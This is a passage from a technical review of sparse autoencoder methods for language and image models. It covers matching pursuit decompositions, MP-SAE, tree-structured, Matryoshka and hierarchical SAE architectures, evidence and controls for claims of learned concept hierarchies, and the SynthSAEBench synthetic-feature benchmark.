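Peng and colleagues applied orthogonal matching pursuit to a latent from one of their smaller SAEs, which has 4,096 latents. This latent responds to several meanings of "transform". It is active on a list of mathematical transforms, a description of an electrical transformer, and the question "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", which refers to the Transformers franchise without naming it.

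The candidates were all 131,072 decoder directions from their largest SAE. Peng and colleagues allowed negative coefficients and stopped when the squared error fell to 0.05 or below. The fit needed 17 terms. Its squared error was 0.0493, and its cosine with the original direction was 0.975. These were the five largest positive coefficients:

| Latent in the larger SAE | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| The word "transform" | 0.676 |
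| The Transformers franchise | 0.196 |
| Change | 0.167 |
| Electrical transformers | 0.162 |
| Combinations of mathematical transformations, such as rotations and reflections | 0.059 |

The fit explains about 95% of the direction's squared length. By the chance-level formula used for meta-SAEs, 17 picks from the same number of random directions would explain about 13%. So the smaller SAE's direction is clearly built from material that the larger SAE also contains. Some of this overlap is expected for any latent, since both SAEs learned from the same data.

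The list of parts is less certain than the fit, because it leaves out 12 of the 17 terms, some of which may be negative, and because many of the chosen directions must point partly the same way. If all 17 were perpendicular, the five in the table would explain 55% of the squared length. The other 12 would add at most 4%, since the algorithm chose them later and none could have a coefficient larger than 0.059. The actual total is 95%. Perhaps the latents for the franchise and for electrical transformers each contain some of the direction for the word "transform". If so, those latents are composed too, and their coefficients don't measure separate parts.

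Peng and colleagues call the larger SAE's latents "empirical proxies, rather than certified atomic directions", and they present the example only as an illustration. One could check the proxies by decomposing each one, using the other 131,071 directions as candidates. If the franchise latent could be decomposed as easily as the original latent, it would be a poor choice of atom.

The latent also activates differently from "blue square". On the question about autobots, the franchise latent in the larger SAE has an activation of 0.242 and the one for electrical transformers has 0.032, while the other three in the table are inactive. The original latent can be active when only some of its parts are present, so it is closer to *A or B* than to *A and B*. The direction is a sum in both cases, and matching pursuit uses only the direction, so it can't distinguish an ambiguous latent from a conjunction.

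An input can also activate one of the parts without activating the whole latent. The "change" latent in the larger SAE activates on questions such as how to change an Azure subscription, and Peng and colleagues found that many inputs that activate it do not activate the "transform" latent. Using the decomposition to predict when "transform" is active would therefore produce many false positives from "change".

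A short, accurate fit that beats a suitable control shows that a latent's direction is a sparse sum of the chosen candidates. Other evidence is needed to show that those candidates are simpler than the latent. A poor fit is less conclusive, because the right parts may be missing from the list or the algorithm may have taken a wrong first step.

### Matching pursuit as an encoder

The other use of matching pursuit is to decompose the model's activations, with training adjusting the candidate directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) does this with an SAE called MP-SAE. An ordinary SAE's encoder decides which latents are active in a single pass. MP-SAE's encoder starts with the whole activation, chooses the latent whose direction best matches it, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats the process on what is left. The encoder and decoder share one set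 of directions, which training adjusts to reduce the final reconstruction error.

The method is meant for hierarchies. A single-pass encoder works best when all the directions are nearly perpendicular, because overlapping latents otherwise respond to each other's inputs. Costa and colleagues argue that a hierarchy needs a weaker condition, which they call conditional orthogonality. If ℓ(i) is the level of concept i in the hierarchy, then

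$$d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j).$$

The directions for "greyhound" and "poodle" can overlap, since they are on the same level, but both must be perpendicular to the direction for "dog". The idea comes from earlier research on language models, which found that parent and child directions tend to be perpendicular, while directions for categories on the same level often overlap.

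The link with matching pursuit is a short proof. Let $d_j$ be the latent just chosen and $r_{t-1}$ the residual before the step. The new residual is

$$r_t = r_{t-1} - (d_j \cdot r_{t-1})\, d_j.$$

Taking the dot product with $d_j$ gives

$$d_j \cdot r_t = d_j \cdot r_{t-1} - (d_j \cdot r_{t-1})(d_j \cdot d_j) = 0,$$

because $d_j$ has length 1. So once the encoder has chosen "dog", nothing in the direction of "dog" remains, and the next latent has to explain something else.

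However, the proof shows only that the residual is perpendicular to the latest latent, which is weaker than conditional orthogonality. In the "blue square" example, the residual is perpendicular to "blue square" after the first step, but not after plain matching pursuit subtracts "blue". Costa and colleagues report that residuals in trained MP-SAEs are often nearly perpendicular to all the latents chosen so far, but the algorithm does not guarantee this. The next latent doesn't have to be perpendicular to the previous one either. In the same example, the algorithm can choose "blue" right after "blue square", even though their cosine is 0.71.

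If an MP-SAE learns perpendicular directions for parents and children, that may be only weak evidence that the model's own directions are perpendicular. As the "greyhound" identity showed, a child's direction can include more or less of its parent's without changing the activations it describes. If the encoder always chooses "dog" first, the subtraction removes everything along the "dog" direction, including any part that came from the model's "greyhound" direction. Training then favours a "greyhound" latent perpendicular to "dog", whether or not the model's own "greyhound" direction is.

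### A small tree

Costa and colleagues first tested MP-SAE on synthetic data with 20 planted concepts in 20 dimensions. Eleven were parents, and three of these had three children each. Every input contained one parent and sometimes one of its children, for an average of 1.36 concepts. Concept strengths had a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Parents were always perpendicular to children, while the cosine between children of the same parent, or between parents, varied from 0 to 0.9.

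| Cosine within a level | Ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs | Matryoshka SAE | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absorbed parents into children | Sometimes avoided absorption, but made siblings negatively correlated | Recovered every concept |
| 0.3 | Absorbed parents, but captured some of the overlap | Inconsistent, and missed the overlap | Recovered every concept |
| 0.6 | Captured some of the overlap | Missed the overlap | Kept the levels apart and captured some of the overlap |
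| 0.9 | Captured some similarity between children | Degraded | Kept the levels apart but merged siblings |

MP-SAE did best, but the test suited it in two ways. First, twenty directions fit into 20 dimensions without superposition, so unrelated concepts didn't interfere with each other. Second, the other SAEs had to average 1.36 active latents, while MP-SAE could keep choosing latents until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or it stopped finding new ones.

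That rule discourages absorption. Suppose an MP-SAE has a latent for an equal mixture of a perpendicular parent and child. Because the parent and child vary independently in strength, the mixture rarely fits exactly. On about 84% of inputs with both, it would leave a residual longer than 0.05, and the encoder would have to select more latents. Absorbing the parent would therefore save few steps. Absorption would be more advantageous with a looser tolerance or a limit on the number of steps. In later tests, MP-SAE failed to recover planted features in superposition.

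### Digits, images and captions

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained five types of SAE directly on images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 latents and a target of ten active per image. In MP-SAE, the latents with the highest average activations looked like idealised digits, and the encoder tended to choose them in its first few steps. The latents it used most often looked like pen strokes and tended to come later. On one image of a zero with a stray stroke inside it, two latents captured the overall shape and the stroke, and later ones refined the outline. Three of the other four types built digits mainly out of strokes, while the ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty relied mainly on whole digits.

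Costa and colleagues see the move from coarse to fine as a hint of hierarchy. But a typical zero is a near-parallel candidate, like "blue square", and the strokes that follow correct it. It is not a part of a particular zero in the way that a stroke is. The SAEs that build a digit from strokes are arguably better at finding its parts, even though MP-SAE reconstructs the digit more accurately.

The experiments also used the Babel function to compare how much the latents overlap. For r = 5, this is the largest sum of absolute cosines between any one direction in the dictionary and the five directions most similar to it. MP-SAE's dictionary had more overlap than the others, but the latents selected for any one image had less. The "feature composition" score, which covers the whole dictionary, could therefore penalize an MP-SAE even if its similar latents are rarely selected together.

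Low overlap among the chosen latents is weaker evidence of structure than it may seem, because the algorithm would tend to choose dissimilar latents from any dictionary. Once the encoder has subtracted one latent, a near-duplicate has almost nothing left to match. Costa and colleagues also cite a result that matching pursuit can recover the right latents from an overlapping dictionary if the overlap stays within small groups. Dog breeds might form such a group, but coloured shapes would not, because "blue square" overlaps with "red square", which overlaps with "red circle", and so on through the whole set.

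In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues then tested MP-SAE on four large image models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT), with dictionaries 25 times as wide as the activations. MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other SAEs at similar sparsity in all four. On DINOv2, its error kept falling as they let it choose more latents than in training, whereas the error of TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active latents, could rise. The same happened in a small language model trained on children's stories, where training had used 100 active latents. MP-SAE's error keeps falling because each step of its algorithm can only shorten the residual.

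The experiment on images and captions bears more directly on composition. CLIP places both in one space, so a picture of a zebra ends up near the words "a zebra in the savannah". An ordinary SAE often learns one latent for zebras in pictures and another for zebras in text. Each could be a composed latent, made of "zebra" and either "picture" or "text". To measure this separation, *From Flat to Hierarchical* scores each latent by dividing its average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on text. The score is 1 for a latent active only on images and 0 for one active only on text.

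The SAEs learned from about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions, with five latents active at a time. Most latents in the ordinary SAEs scored near 0 or 1, while many more in MP-SAE scored in the middle. Costa and colleagues suggest that the encoder first removes what is specific to images or text and then finds the shared concept in the residual. If so, MP-SAE has separated "zebra" from "picture". But latents that only correct small leftover errors in both kinds of input would also score near 0.5. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to check whether the middle-scoring latents respond to the same subject in images and text.

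### Trials on Gemma 2 2B

One of the researchers who named feature absorption later tried MP-SAE on a larger language model, partly hoping it would solve absorption. He trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 latents on 300 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at the same L0, either 85 or 265.

The MP-SAEs again had the best reconstruction. But they did worse than the other SAEs in tests that used 1 or 16 latents to classify text from a collection of more than 140 data sets. They also had much higher absorption rates than the BatchTopK SAEs, while the Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest. He cautioned that this was not a rigorous analysis, since he had trained only a few SAEs on one layer. The absorption metric might also work differently for MP-SAEs, though he could not think of a reason it would.

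Matching pursuit can separate parents from children when both have clean latents, but it also makes absorbing the parent easier, which probably explains the extra absorption. Suppose the dictionary contains "dog" and an absorbed latent for "greyhound + dog". On a greyhound, the absorbed latent matches the whole activation, so subtracting it leaves nothing for "dog" to match, and the encoder never chooses "dog". An ordinary encoder has to learn a negative weight to keep "dog" inactive on greyhounds, whereas in an MP-SAE the subtraction does this automatically. These MP-SAEs also had a limit on the number of steps, so absorbing "dog" freed a step for another latent.

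MP-SAE is also slow, because each step takes as much computation as the entire encoder of an ordinary SAE and has to wait for the previous step. On one high-end GPU, an MP-SAE took about 24 hours to train, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE. Without a limit on the number of steps, training could take more than 100 hours. A version that always took 85 steps trained more than three times as fast as the standard one and reconstructed activations slightly better.

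### Features the model may not be able to read

Better reconstruction shows that MP-SAE's latents describe activations more efficiently, but not that the model uses them. Bricken and colleagues chose an ordinary SAE over stronger methods partly because a stronger method might recover features that the network cannot access. A later layer applies roughly one linear step to an activation, followed by a simple nonlinearity. It has no obvious way to subtract one feature, process the remainder and repeat this 85 times.

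Costa and colleagues see the same property as an advantage. Each residual depends on which latents the encoder has already chosen, so the encoder can detect features that no single linear map could pick out of the original activation. They suggest these features might account for some of the variance that ordinary SAEs leave unexplained.

A linear probe could help show whether a given latent is a real feature or a product of the order in which the encoder subtracted everything else. If a probe trained on the original activations can predict when the latent is active, a later layer could probably detect it too. If the probe fails, the latent could be a product of that order, but it may still be a real feature that the model detects in a more complicated way. Changing the order, for example by forcing the encoder to begin with its second choice, would show how much the latent depends on it.

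## Does building a hierarchy into the dictionary show that one exists?

Researchers use coverage, most meta-SAEs, and matching pursuit decompositions of latent directions to look for structure in an existing dictionary. MP-SAE encourages a hierarchy during training by subtracting one latent's contribution at a time. Other researchers build the hierarchy in more directly, either by letting a child latent be active only with its parent or by training the general latents to reconstruct the input without the specific ones. These dictionaries usually have less absorption than ordinary SAEs, but their parent-child pairs are hard to interpret as findings about the model, because the architecture or training objective would produce such pairs whether or not the model has a hierarchy.

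### Sparse coding on a tree

The idea is older than SAEs. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Sparse Hierarchical Dictionary Learning*, arranged the elements of a dictionary in a tree and allowed an element to have a non-zero coefficient only if its parent has one too. To enforce this, they put each element in a group with all its descendants and penalised the size of every group:

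$$\Omega(\alpha) = \sum_g w_g\, \lVert \alpha_g \rVert,$$

where $\alpha_g$ holds the coefficients in group g and $w_g$ is the group's weight. For a tree with "dog" at the top, "greyhound" and "poodle" below it, and all weights equal to 1, this is

$$\Omega = \lVert (\alpha_{\text{dog}}, \alpha_{\text{grey}}, \alpha_{\text{poodle}}) \rVert + |\alpha_{\text{grey}}| + |\alpha_{\text{poodle}}|.$$

A penalty on a group's length tends to set the whole group to zero at once. "Greyhound" can be zero on its own, but when "dog" is zero, both breeds are zero too.

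To find the coefficients for an input, the algorithm alternates between two steps. A gradient step improves the reconstruction, and a proximal step then shrinks the resulting coefficients u by finding the v that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - v \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \Omega(v).$$

Because the groups overlap, one might expect to need many rounds of adjustment. Jenatton and colleagues proved that a single pass from the bottom of the tree to the top gives the exact answer, if the size of a group is either its Euclidean length or its largest absolute value. With Euclidean length, the pass multiplies each group by 1 − λw/‖v‖, or by zero if that number is negative. Here is the pass for λ = 0.5:

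| Stage | Dog | Greyhound | Poodle |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the gradient step | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Shrink each breed by 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Multiply the whole family by 1 − 0.5/1.08 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0 |

If the family's length had been below 0.5 after the breeds shrank, all three coefficients would have become zero.

This penalty also changes the incentive for absorption. Suppose "dog" and "greyhound" are perpendicular and both have strength 1 when the input is a greyhound. If the greyhound element absorbs "dog" completely, an L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41, but the tree penalty rises from 2.41 to 2.83. Partial absorption still lowers the tree penalty slightly, to a minimum of 2.30 when the greyhound direction contains about a third of "dog". If the penalty uses the largest absolute value instead of Euclidean length, even partial absorption raises it.

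The rule can fail if coefficients must be non-negative, as they are in SAEs. Suppose the gradient step gives −0.2 for "dog", 1.5 for "greyhound" and 0.3 for "poodle". The algorithm replaces −0.2 with 0, and the pass ends with 0.5 for "greyhound" and 0 for "dog". Jenatton and colleagues mention this problem in a longer paper, *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2010).

That paper also compared how well tree-structured dictionaries and ordinary, flat ones of the same size filled in missing pixels in small patches of photographs not used in training. With half the pixels missing, the squared error (times 100) was 18.6 for the tree and 19.3 for the flat dictionary. With 90% missing, it was 65.9 against 72.1. The tree's elements often went from coarse patterns near the top to fine ones near the bottom. A tree of 13 topics learned from machine learning papers had common function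 words at the top and subjects such as neuroscience below. But tree and flat dictionaries did about equally well when used to learn topics for classifying newsgroup posts.

Jenatton and colleagues chose the shape of each tree before training. In one, the top element had ten children and each element in the next three levels had two. They did not consider this a problem because "the dictionary elements will *self-organize* to match the prior". This self-organization is a good reason to use a tree, but it also means the tree's shape is not a finding about photographs.

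### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has no explicit tree. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and require several prefixes of the list to reconstruct the input on their own. The loss is

$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b^{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert^2,$$

plus a term that discourages latents from never being active. In the main experiment on Gemma 2 2B, M contained five sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536.

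The smaller prefixes penalize absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "snake" is only in the next one. Without absorption, the smallest dictionary reconstructs the "starts with S" part of "snake" and misses the rest, for a squared error of 1. If the "snake" latent absorbs "starts with S", the smallest dictionary reconstructs neither part and its error is 2. Absorption still saves an active latent, but it now also increases the reconstruction error.

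At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE did slightly worse than a BatchTopK SAE at reconstruction and much better on the measures related to hierarchy:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter (splitting) | 3 | 1 |

In the children's-story model, the latent for female words in an SAE with 1,000 latents no longer covered "Lily". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the broad latent intact and also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue". But on a model trained on chess games, where the properties of the board are known, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other types at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. Matryoshka SAEs also took about 50% longer to train.

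The narrow prefixes tend to hedge, as narrow dictionaries usually do. Chanin and colleagues, in their work on hedging, found that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because the early latents have to compensate for children that aren't in their prefix. Giving the narrower prefixes less weight, with a multiplier of about 0.75, improved several scores, though they don't expect any setting to remove both problems. Bussmann and colleagues also tried giving the smaller dictionaries less weight, and absorption got worse.

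The loss also does not require the early latents to be parents. *HiPACE* (2026) considers the extreme case where the smallest dictionary has one latent. In its synthetic data, the average input contains the parent and a little of every child, so the argument that the first latent matches the parent needs an extra assumption about the data or the training. *SAE++* (2026) studies a simplified version in which the decoder directions are perpendicular and each prefix reconstructs as much of the input as its directions allow. The best solution then orders the directions by how much the data vary along them, as in principal component analysis. Any data set has such an order, whether or not it contains a hierarchy. Real Matryoshka SAEs are sparse and nonlinear, so they need not behave this way, but an early latent can still be one that accounts for a lot of variance as easily as one that is general.

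### A small dictionary under each parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, make the links between parents and children explicit. Their hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) has a top-level dictionary, and each latent in it has its own small SAE. If K is the set of active top-level latents, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K} \Big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, \text{SAE}_j(V_j x) \Big).$$

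The first term is the parent's usual contribution. For the other, the matrix $V_j$ reduces the activation to a few dimensions, the small SAE picks one child, and $U_j$ maps the result back to the original space. With 32 parents active and 16 children under each parent, the model runs 32 of these small SAEs, each in only four dimensions. The loss is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + 0.1\, \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{top}} \rVert^2$$

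plus small penalties. The term with weight 0.1 requires the parents to reconstruct something by themselves, so that they don't merely switch their children on.

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, recorded on Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed activations better than flat TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents, and one version with 64 children per parent matched a flat SAE that needed four times as much computation. The H-SAEs also had less absorption.

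Another test compared the eight most active latents at the end of an English passage with those at the end of its translation. On average, English and French shared about 3.1 of the eight in the flat SAE and about 3.8 in the H-SAE. The other five language pairs also shared more in the H-SAE.

Whether the reconstruction comparison is fair depends on which resources we count. Children add little computation because most of them are inactive. But each of the 32 active parents can activate one child, so the H-SAE can describe an activation with up to 64 numbers, compared with 32 for the flat SAE. With 16 children per parent, it also stores about five times as many parameters per top-level latent, mostly in the matrices $U_j$ and $V_j$. This extra capacity could explain some of the improvement even if the parents and children were not meaningfully related.

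The evidence for the hierarchy itself consists of examples. A latent for marriage has children for divorce, engagement and the word "marriage". A latent for airports has children for American airports, the size of an airport and the word "airport". A latent for the San Francisco Bay Area has a child for Stanford. The children are clearly related to their parents, but a divorce is not a kind of marriage, and Stanford is not a kind of Bay Area. It would be more accurate to say that each child is active only within its parent's topic.

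### Gating by the parent

Cao and colleagues combine a gate with the nested loss. Their Tree SAE divides its latents into levels and assigns each latent a parent from an earlier level or the root, which is always on. A latent's final activation is

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if its parent is the root or } f_{\text{parent}(i)}^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If $\hat{x}_t$ is the contribution of level t, the main part of the loss is

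$$L = \sum_{l} \Big\lVert x - \sum_{t \le l} \hat{x}_t \Big\rVert^2.$$

This has the same form as the Matryoshka loss, with levels in place of prefixes.

A fixed tree wastes latents, because a child whose parent is seldom active gets little training. The Tree SAE therefore moves dead children, those inactive for 10 million tokens, to new parents during training. For each parent, it divides the total loss on inputs where that parent is active by the number of children the parent has. The next child goes to the parent with the highest result. For example, if two parents have total losses of 90 and 30 and there are four children to place, the first parent gets three and the second gets one.

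In a four-level Tree SAE, this procedure reduced the share of dead latents in the third level from 8% to almost zero, though Cao and colleagues still list a high number of dead latents among the method's limitations. The procedure also assigns children to parents with a lot of error left to explain, which are often the most active ones, regardless of meaning. It relies on further training to make each pair related.

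The Tree SAE was compared with three other SAE types on GPT-2 Small. Each SAE had 24,576 latents, and the L0 settings for most types ranged from 32 to 80.

| Measure | Tree SAE compared with TopK | Compared with Matryoshka | Compared with MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption and splitting | Better | Similar | Much better |
| Average maximum cosine | Lower | Slightly higher | Lower |
| Reconstruction | Better | Better | Worse |
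| Interpretability of latents | Similar | Similar | Better |
| Errors among parent-child pairs | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |

For the last row, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from each SAE and trained a probe for each of their candidate children. A parent-child pair passed if both latents' decoder directions were among the five in the dictionary closest to the probe's direction. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they did not simply duplicate one another.

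### Why a gated pair is weak evidence

The gate would give every assigned child a coverage of 1 even in a Tree SAE trained on random noise. Because the gate is easy to satisfy, a badly chosen parent may not harm the reconstruction enough for training to avoid it.

Suppose features A and B are independent, perpendicular and of strength 1, and the latent for B is a child of the latent for A. The parent can become very slightly active on B, say at 0.01, and the child can subtract the error this causes. On an input that contains only B, the reconstruction is

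$$0.01\,A + (B - 0.01\,A) = B.$$

The same two latents also exactly reconstruct inputs with A alone and inputs with both A and B. An ordinary encoder can produce the required activations, so the dictionary can represent two unrelated features as parent and child without losing accuracy. The only drawback is an extra active latent whenever B occurs without A, which raises the L0 from 0.60 to 0.81 if each feature is present on 30% of inputs.

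The latent for expressions of time looks like a real case of this. It was weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", and that was enough for one of its child latents to specialise in party names.

The reconstruction condition would reject the pair A and B, since the parent's direction is unrelated to B. But the Tree SAE's training also encourages pairs to meet that condition. The upper levels have to reconstruct the child's inputs without the child, which pulls the parent's direction towards whatever the child represents. Cao and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that the nested loss avoids solutions in which the parent's direction is unrelated to the child's concept. They present this as an advantage, which it is if the aim is to build a tidy tree, but it also means that a Tree SAE's high score on the pair test mainly shows that training worked as designed.

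The search for pairs by coverage is somewhat more independent because it ignores the assigned tree. It found more good pairs in Tree SAEs than in the other types of SAE. Within a Tree SAE, the assigned pairs were only slightly better than those found by coverage. However, the assigned pairs all have perfect coverage, so the two methods probably selected many of the same pairs.

### Testing the trees on images

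*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) separates what an architecture guarantees from what it has to learn. The researchers trained six types of SAE, not including the Tree SAE, on activations from image models, with three random seeds each. The H-SAE has a built-in tree, and for the other types they linked latents by coverage.

Coverage is high by construction in both cases, so they needed a measure that doesn't depend on it. For each latent, they calculated how similar the images that activate it are to one another. The images that activate a specific latent such as "tennis racket" should be more alike than those that activate a general one such as "tennis". They then counted how often the child in a pair was more specific than its parent, which should happen about half the time for random pairs.

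The H-SAE scored close to zero on this measure. Its children were active with their parents, as the architecture requires, but they were usually less specific than their parents or had no clear meaning. An ordinary TopK SAE, which has no built-in hierarchy, scored well. About a third of its latents belonged to the hierarchy that Grandien and colleagues extracted, and the children of one parent tended to have similar images. This fits Peng and colleagues' claim that large flat SAEs can recover hierarchies unaided.

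The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes scored around chance. A different kind of Matryoshka SAE, which nests sparsity constraints instead, did better and was the only type with a substantial number of latents at the third level or deeper. On the image model CLIP, the hierarchies had these sizes (averages over the three seeds, with standard deviations):

| Type | Latents in the hierarchy | Parent-child pairs | Greatest depth |
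|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 ± 42 | 3,011 ± 77 | 3.7 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 ± 99 | 1,683 ± 190 | 3.0 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 ± 19 | 6,170 ± 81 | 5.7 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 ± 0 | 5,776 ± 0 | 2.0 |

For MP-SAE, the same procedure found no pairs at all on CLIP, because its training discourages similar latents from being active together.

Grandien and colleagues also found what they call soft absorption, in which a stronger child activation often came with a weaker parent activation, even when both were active. Matryoshka SAEs reduced ordinary absorption but still showed soft absorption, as did the H-SAE. A gate can't prevent it, because it only requires the parent to stay above zero.

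The H-SAE's poor result comes from image models and may not carry over to Gemma 2 2B, where Muchane and colleagues found many sensible examples. But they selected those examples, whereas Grandien and colleagues averaged over all pairs. Applying the latter's measure to the language version would be a straightforward check.

### Tests that a built-in tree could fail

A result is evidence of hierarchy only if it could have come out differently. Coverage in a gated dictionary could not, but several other results could:

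| Paper | Flat dictionary for comparison | Random tree | Several seeds | Known hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenatton and colleagues | Yes, same size | No, but many tree shapes | Compared errors, not trees | No |
| Bussmann and colleagues | Yes, same width and L0 | No | No | Only in synthetic data |
| Muchane and colleagues | Yes, but fewer active latents | No | No | No |
| Cao and colleagues | Yes, same width and L0 | No | No | No |
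| Grandien and colleagues | Yes | Randomly chosen pairs | Compared sizes, not pairs | Used only to check their measures |

#### Better reconstruction than a flat dictionary

A gate only restricts which combinations of elements can be active, so a flat dictionary with the same directions could use the same activations and reach the same error. If a Tree SAE reconstructs better than a TopK SAE of the same width and L0, the improvement must come from an encoder that selects activations better or from easier training. This makes the tree a useful assumption, which is a weaker claim than that the model organises its features in that tree.

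The missing-pixel test by Jenatton and colleagues is more convincing on this point. With 90% of a patch hidden, the algorithm has to infer which elements belong to it, and a tree that encodes which elements occur together should help only if the patches have that structure. The tree's advantage was largest with 90% hidden, but all 13 of the three-level trees they plotted beat flat dictionaries of the same size at that level. That supports some kind of coarse-to-fine organisation, but not one particular tree over another.

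#### Better reconstruction than a random tree

One could test a proposed tree by freezing a trained flat SAE and applying the tree's gates to its latents. If the tree is right, the gates should remove little that matters, and random trees of the same shape, with equally active parents, should do more damage. This would be a better control than training a second Tree SAE with randomly assigned parents, because that SAE's latents would adapt to whatever tree they were given. The test would wrongly penalize absorbed pairs, where the parent is inactive on the child's inputs, so it would work best on a dictionary with little absorption.

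Grandien and colleagues came closest to testing whether the proposed trees reconstruct better than random ones. They used random pairs to set a chance level for measures such as the similarity of siblings, but they did not compare reconstruction.

#### The same tree from different seeds

Two hierarchies can each have 3,000 parent-child pairs and share none, so similar sizes don't show that two training runs learned the same structure. Grandien and colleagues nevertheless take the small variation in their hierarchies' sizes as a sign that the learned structure does not depend on the details of training. The H-SAE's pair count didn't vary at all, because 361 parents with 16 children each always make 5,776 pairs. Testing stability would require matching the latents from two training runs, for example by their decoder directions, and counting the pairs that appear in both.

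Agreement between seeds would still not prove that the relation is a hierarchy. Suppose an H-SAE learns the nine coloured shapes with three parents and three children under each. It can make the colours parents and repeat "square", "circle" and "triangle" under each one, or make the shapes parents and repeat the colours. Both trees reconstruct every input perfectly with two active latents. If colours and shapes vary equally, different seeds may produce different trees, which would be a hint that neither property is above the other. But if colours have larger directions, the top-level reconstruction term favours making them parents, and every seed may produce the same misleading tree.

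#### Agreement with an outside taxonomy

Researchers could also compare a learned tree with one made by people, such as ImageNet's hierarchy of object categories. Grandien and colleagues used ImageNet to check that their measures of specificity and sibling similarity give sensible results for a known hierarchy, but they did not use it to evaluate the trees that the SAEs learned.

Such a comparison would test whether the model's categories resemble ours, which is slightly different from testing whether the tree describes the model. In CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found a latent for "pool" with children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Under a taxonomy of objects, billiards would be an error. But CLIP learned from images with captions, so it may represent these things as similar because they share a word. The same SAE put angels under birds, probably because of their wings.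 Disagreement with the taxonomy could therefore reflect how the model represents things, and agreement is most informative for categories that the architecture does not particularly favor.

### One parent is not enough

Even a tree that passed all these tests would be the wrong form for some latents. A tree gives each latent a single parent, so "blue square" has to go under "blue" or under "square". If it goes under "blue", the tree doesn't show that blue squares are square. For coloured shapes, the H-SAE would instead use a child under "blue" that represents only "square". That reconstructs the input, but it needs a separate "square" latent under every colour, much like the shards that Zhang and Wang describe. With ten colours and ten shapes, such a tree has 110 latents, while separate lists of colours and shapes need only 20.

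When Bussmann and colleagues drew family trees of latents from SAEs of increasing size, some latents had several parents above the threshold. They kept only the highest-scoring parent to make the result easier to display. Grandien and colleagues allow several parents in their hierarchies, so "blue square" can sit under both "blue" and "square". But the links come from coverage, so they don't show whether the parents fully account for the child, as "blue" and "square" do, or only partly, as "scientist" and "German" do for "Einstein".

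## What do planted features reveal about the methods?

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so a researcher who splits "blue square" into "blue" and "square" can't check the result against the true features. Synthetic data makes this check possible because the researcher chooses the features. The researcher adds up their directions to make activations, then trains an SAE on the activations without giving it the directions. Toy models of this kind have shown how composed latents can arise, but we can learn little from a model with five features about how often a method goes wrong among thousands.

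Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) scaled the idea up to 16,384 planted features in *SynthSAEBench*. They regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement for SAEs. Its activations are sums of feature directions by construction, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a language model, whose activations may be only roughly such sums.

### The recipe

Each synthetic activation takes five steps to make:

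1. Give every feature a random direction of length 1, then push the directions slightly apart to reduce chance overlaps. (This happens once, for the whole data set.)
2. Draw one number per feature from a bell curve, with some correlation between features. A feature that should be present with probability p is present if its number exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − p), the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with that probability. For a probability of 5%, the threshold is 1.64.
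3. Remove every child whose parent is absent. If several children of one parent are left, keep one at random.
4. Give each remaining feature a strength. A child's strength is proportional to its parent's, so a faint "dog" comes with a faint "greyhound".
5. Multiply each direction by its strength, add them up and add a constant vector.

Step 3 would make children rarer than intended, so the generator draws them more often to compensate. If "dog" is present on 10% of inputs and "greyhound" should be present on 2%, "greyhound" has to pass its threshold about 20% of the time, and more often if the generator sometimes keeps "poodle" instead.

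| Setting | Standard value |
|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 768 |
| Trees | 128, with four children per parent and three levels below the root |
| Features in trees | 10,880 |
| Average number of features present | 34 |
| Correlation | Rank 25, scale 0.1 |
| Recommended SAE width | 4,096 |

Given the rank and scale, the correlations come from 25 hidden factors, each of which influences every feature by a random amount of about 0.1. The correlation between two features' numbers is a sum of 25 small products, with a standard deviation of √25 × 0.1², or 0.05. Most unrelated features are therefore close to independent, so an SAE gains little by merging them. Nearly all the strong dependence comes from the trees.

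The recommended SAE has a quarter as many latents as there are features, so the benchmark partly measures hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width on purpose, since SAEs for language models are presumably too narrow as well.

### How the scores treat a composed latent

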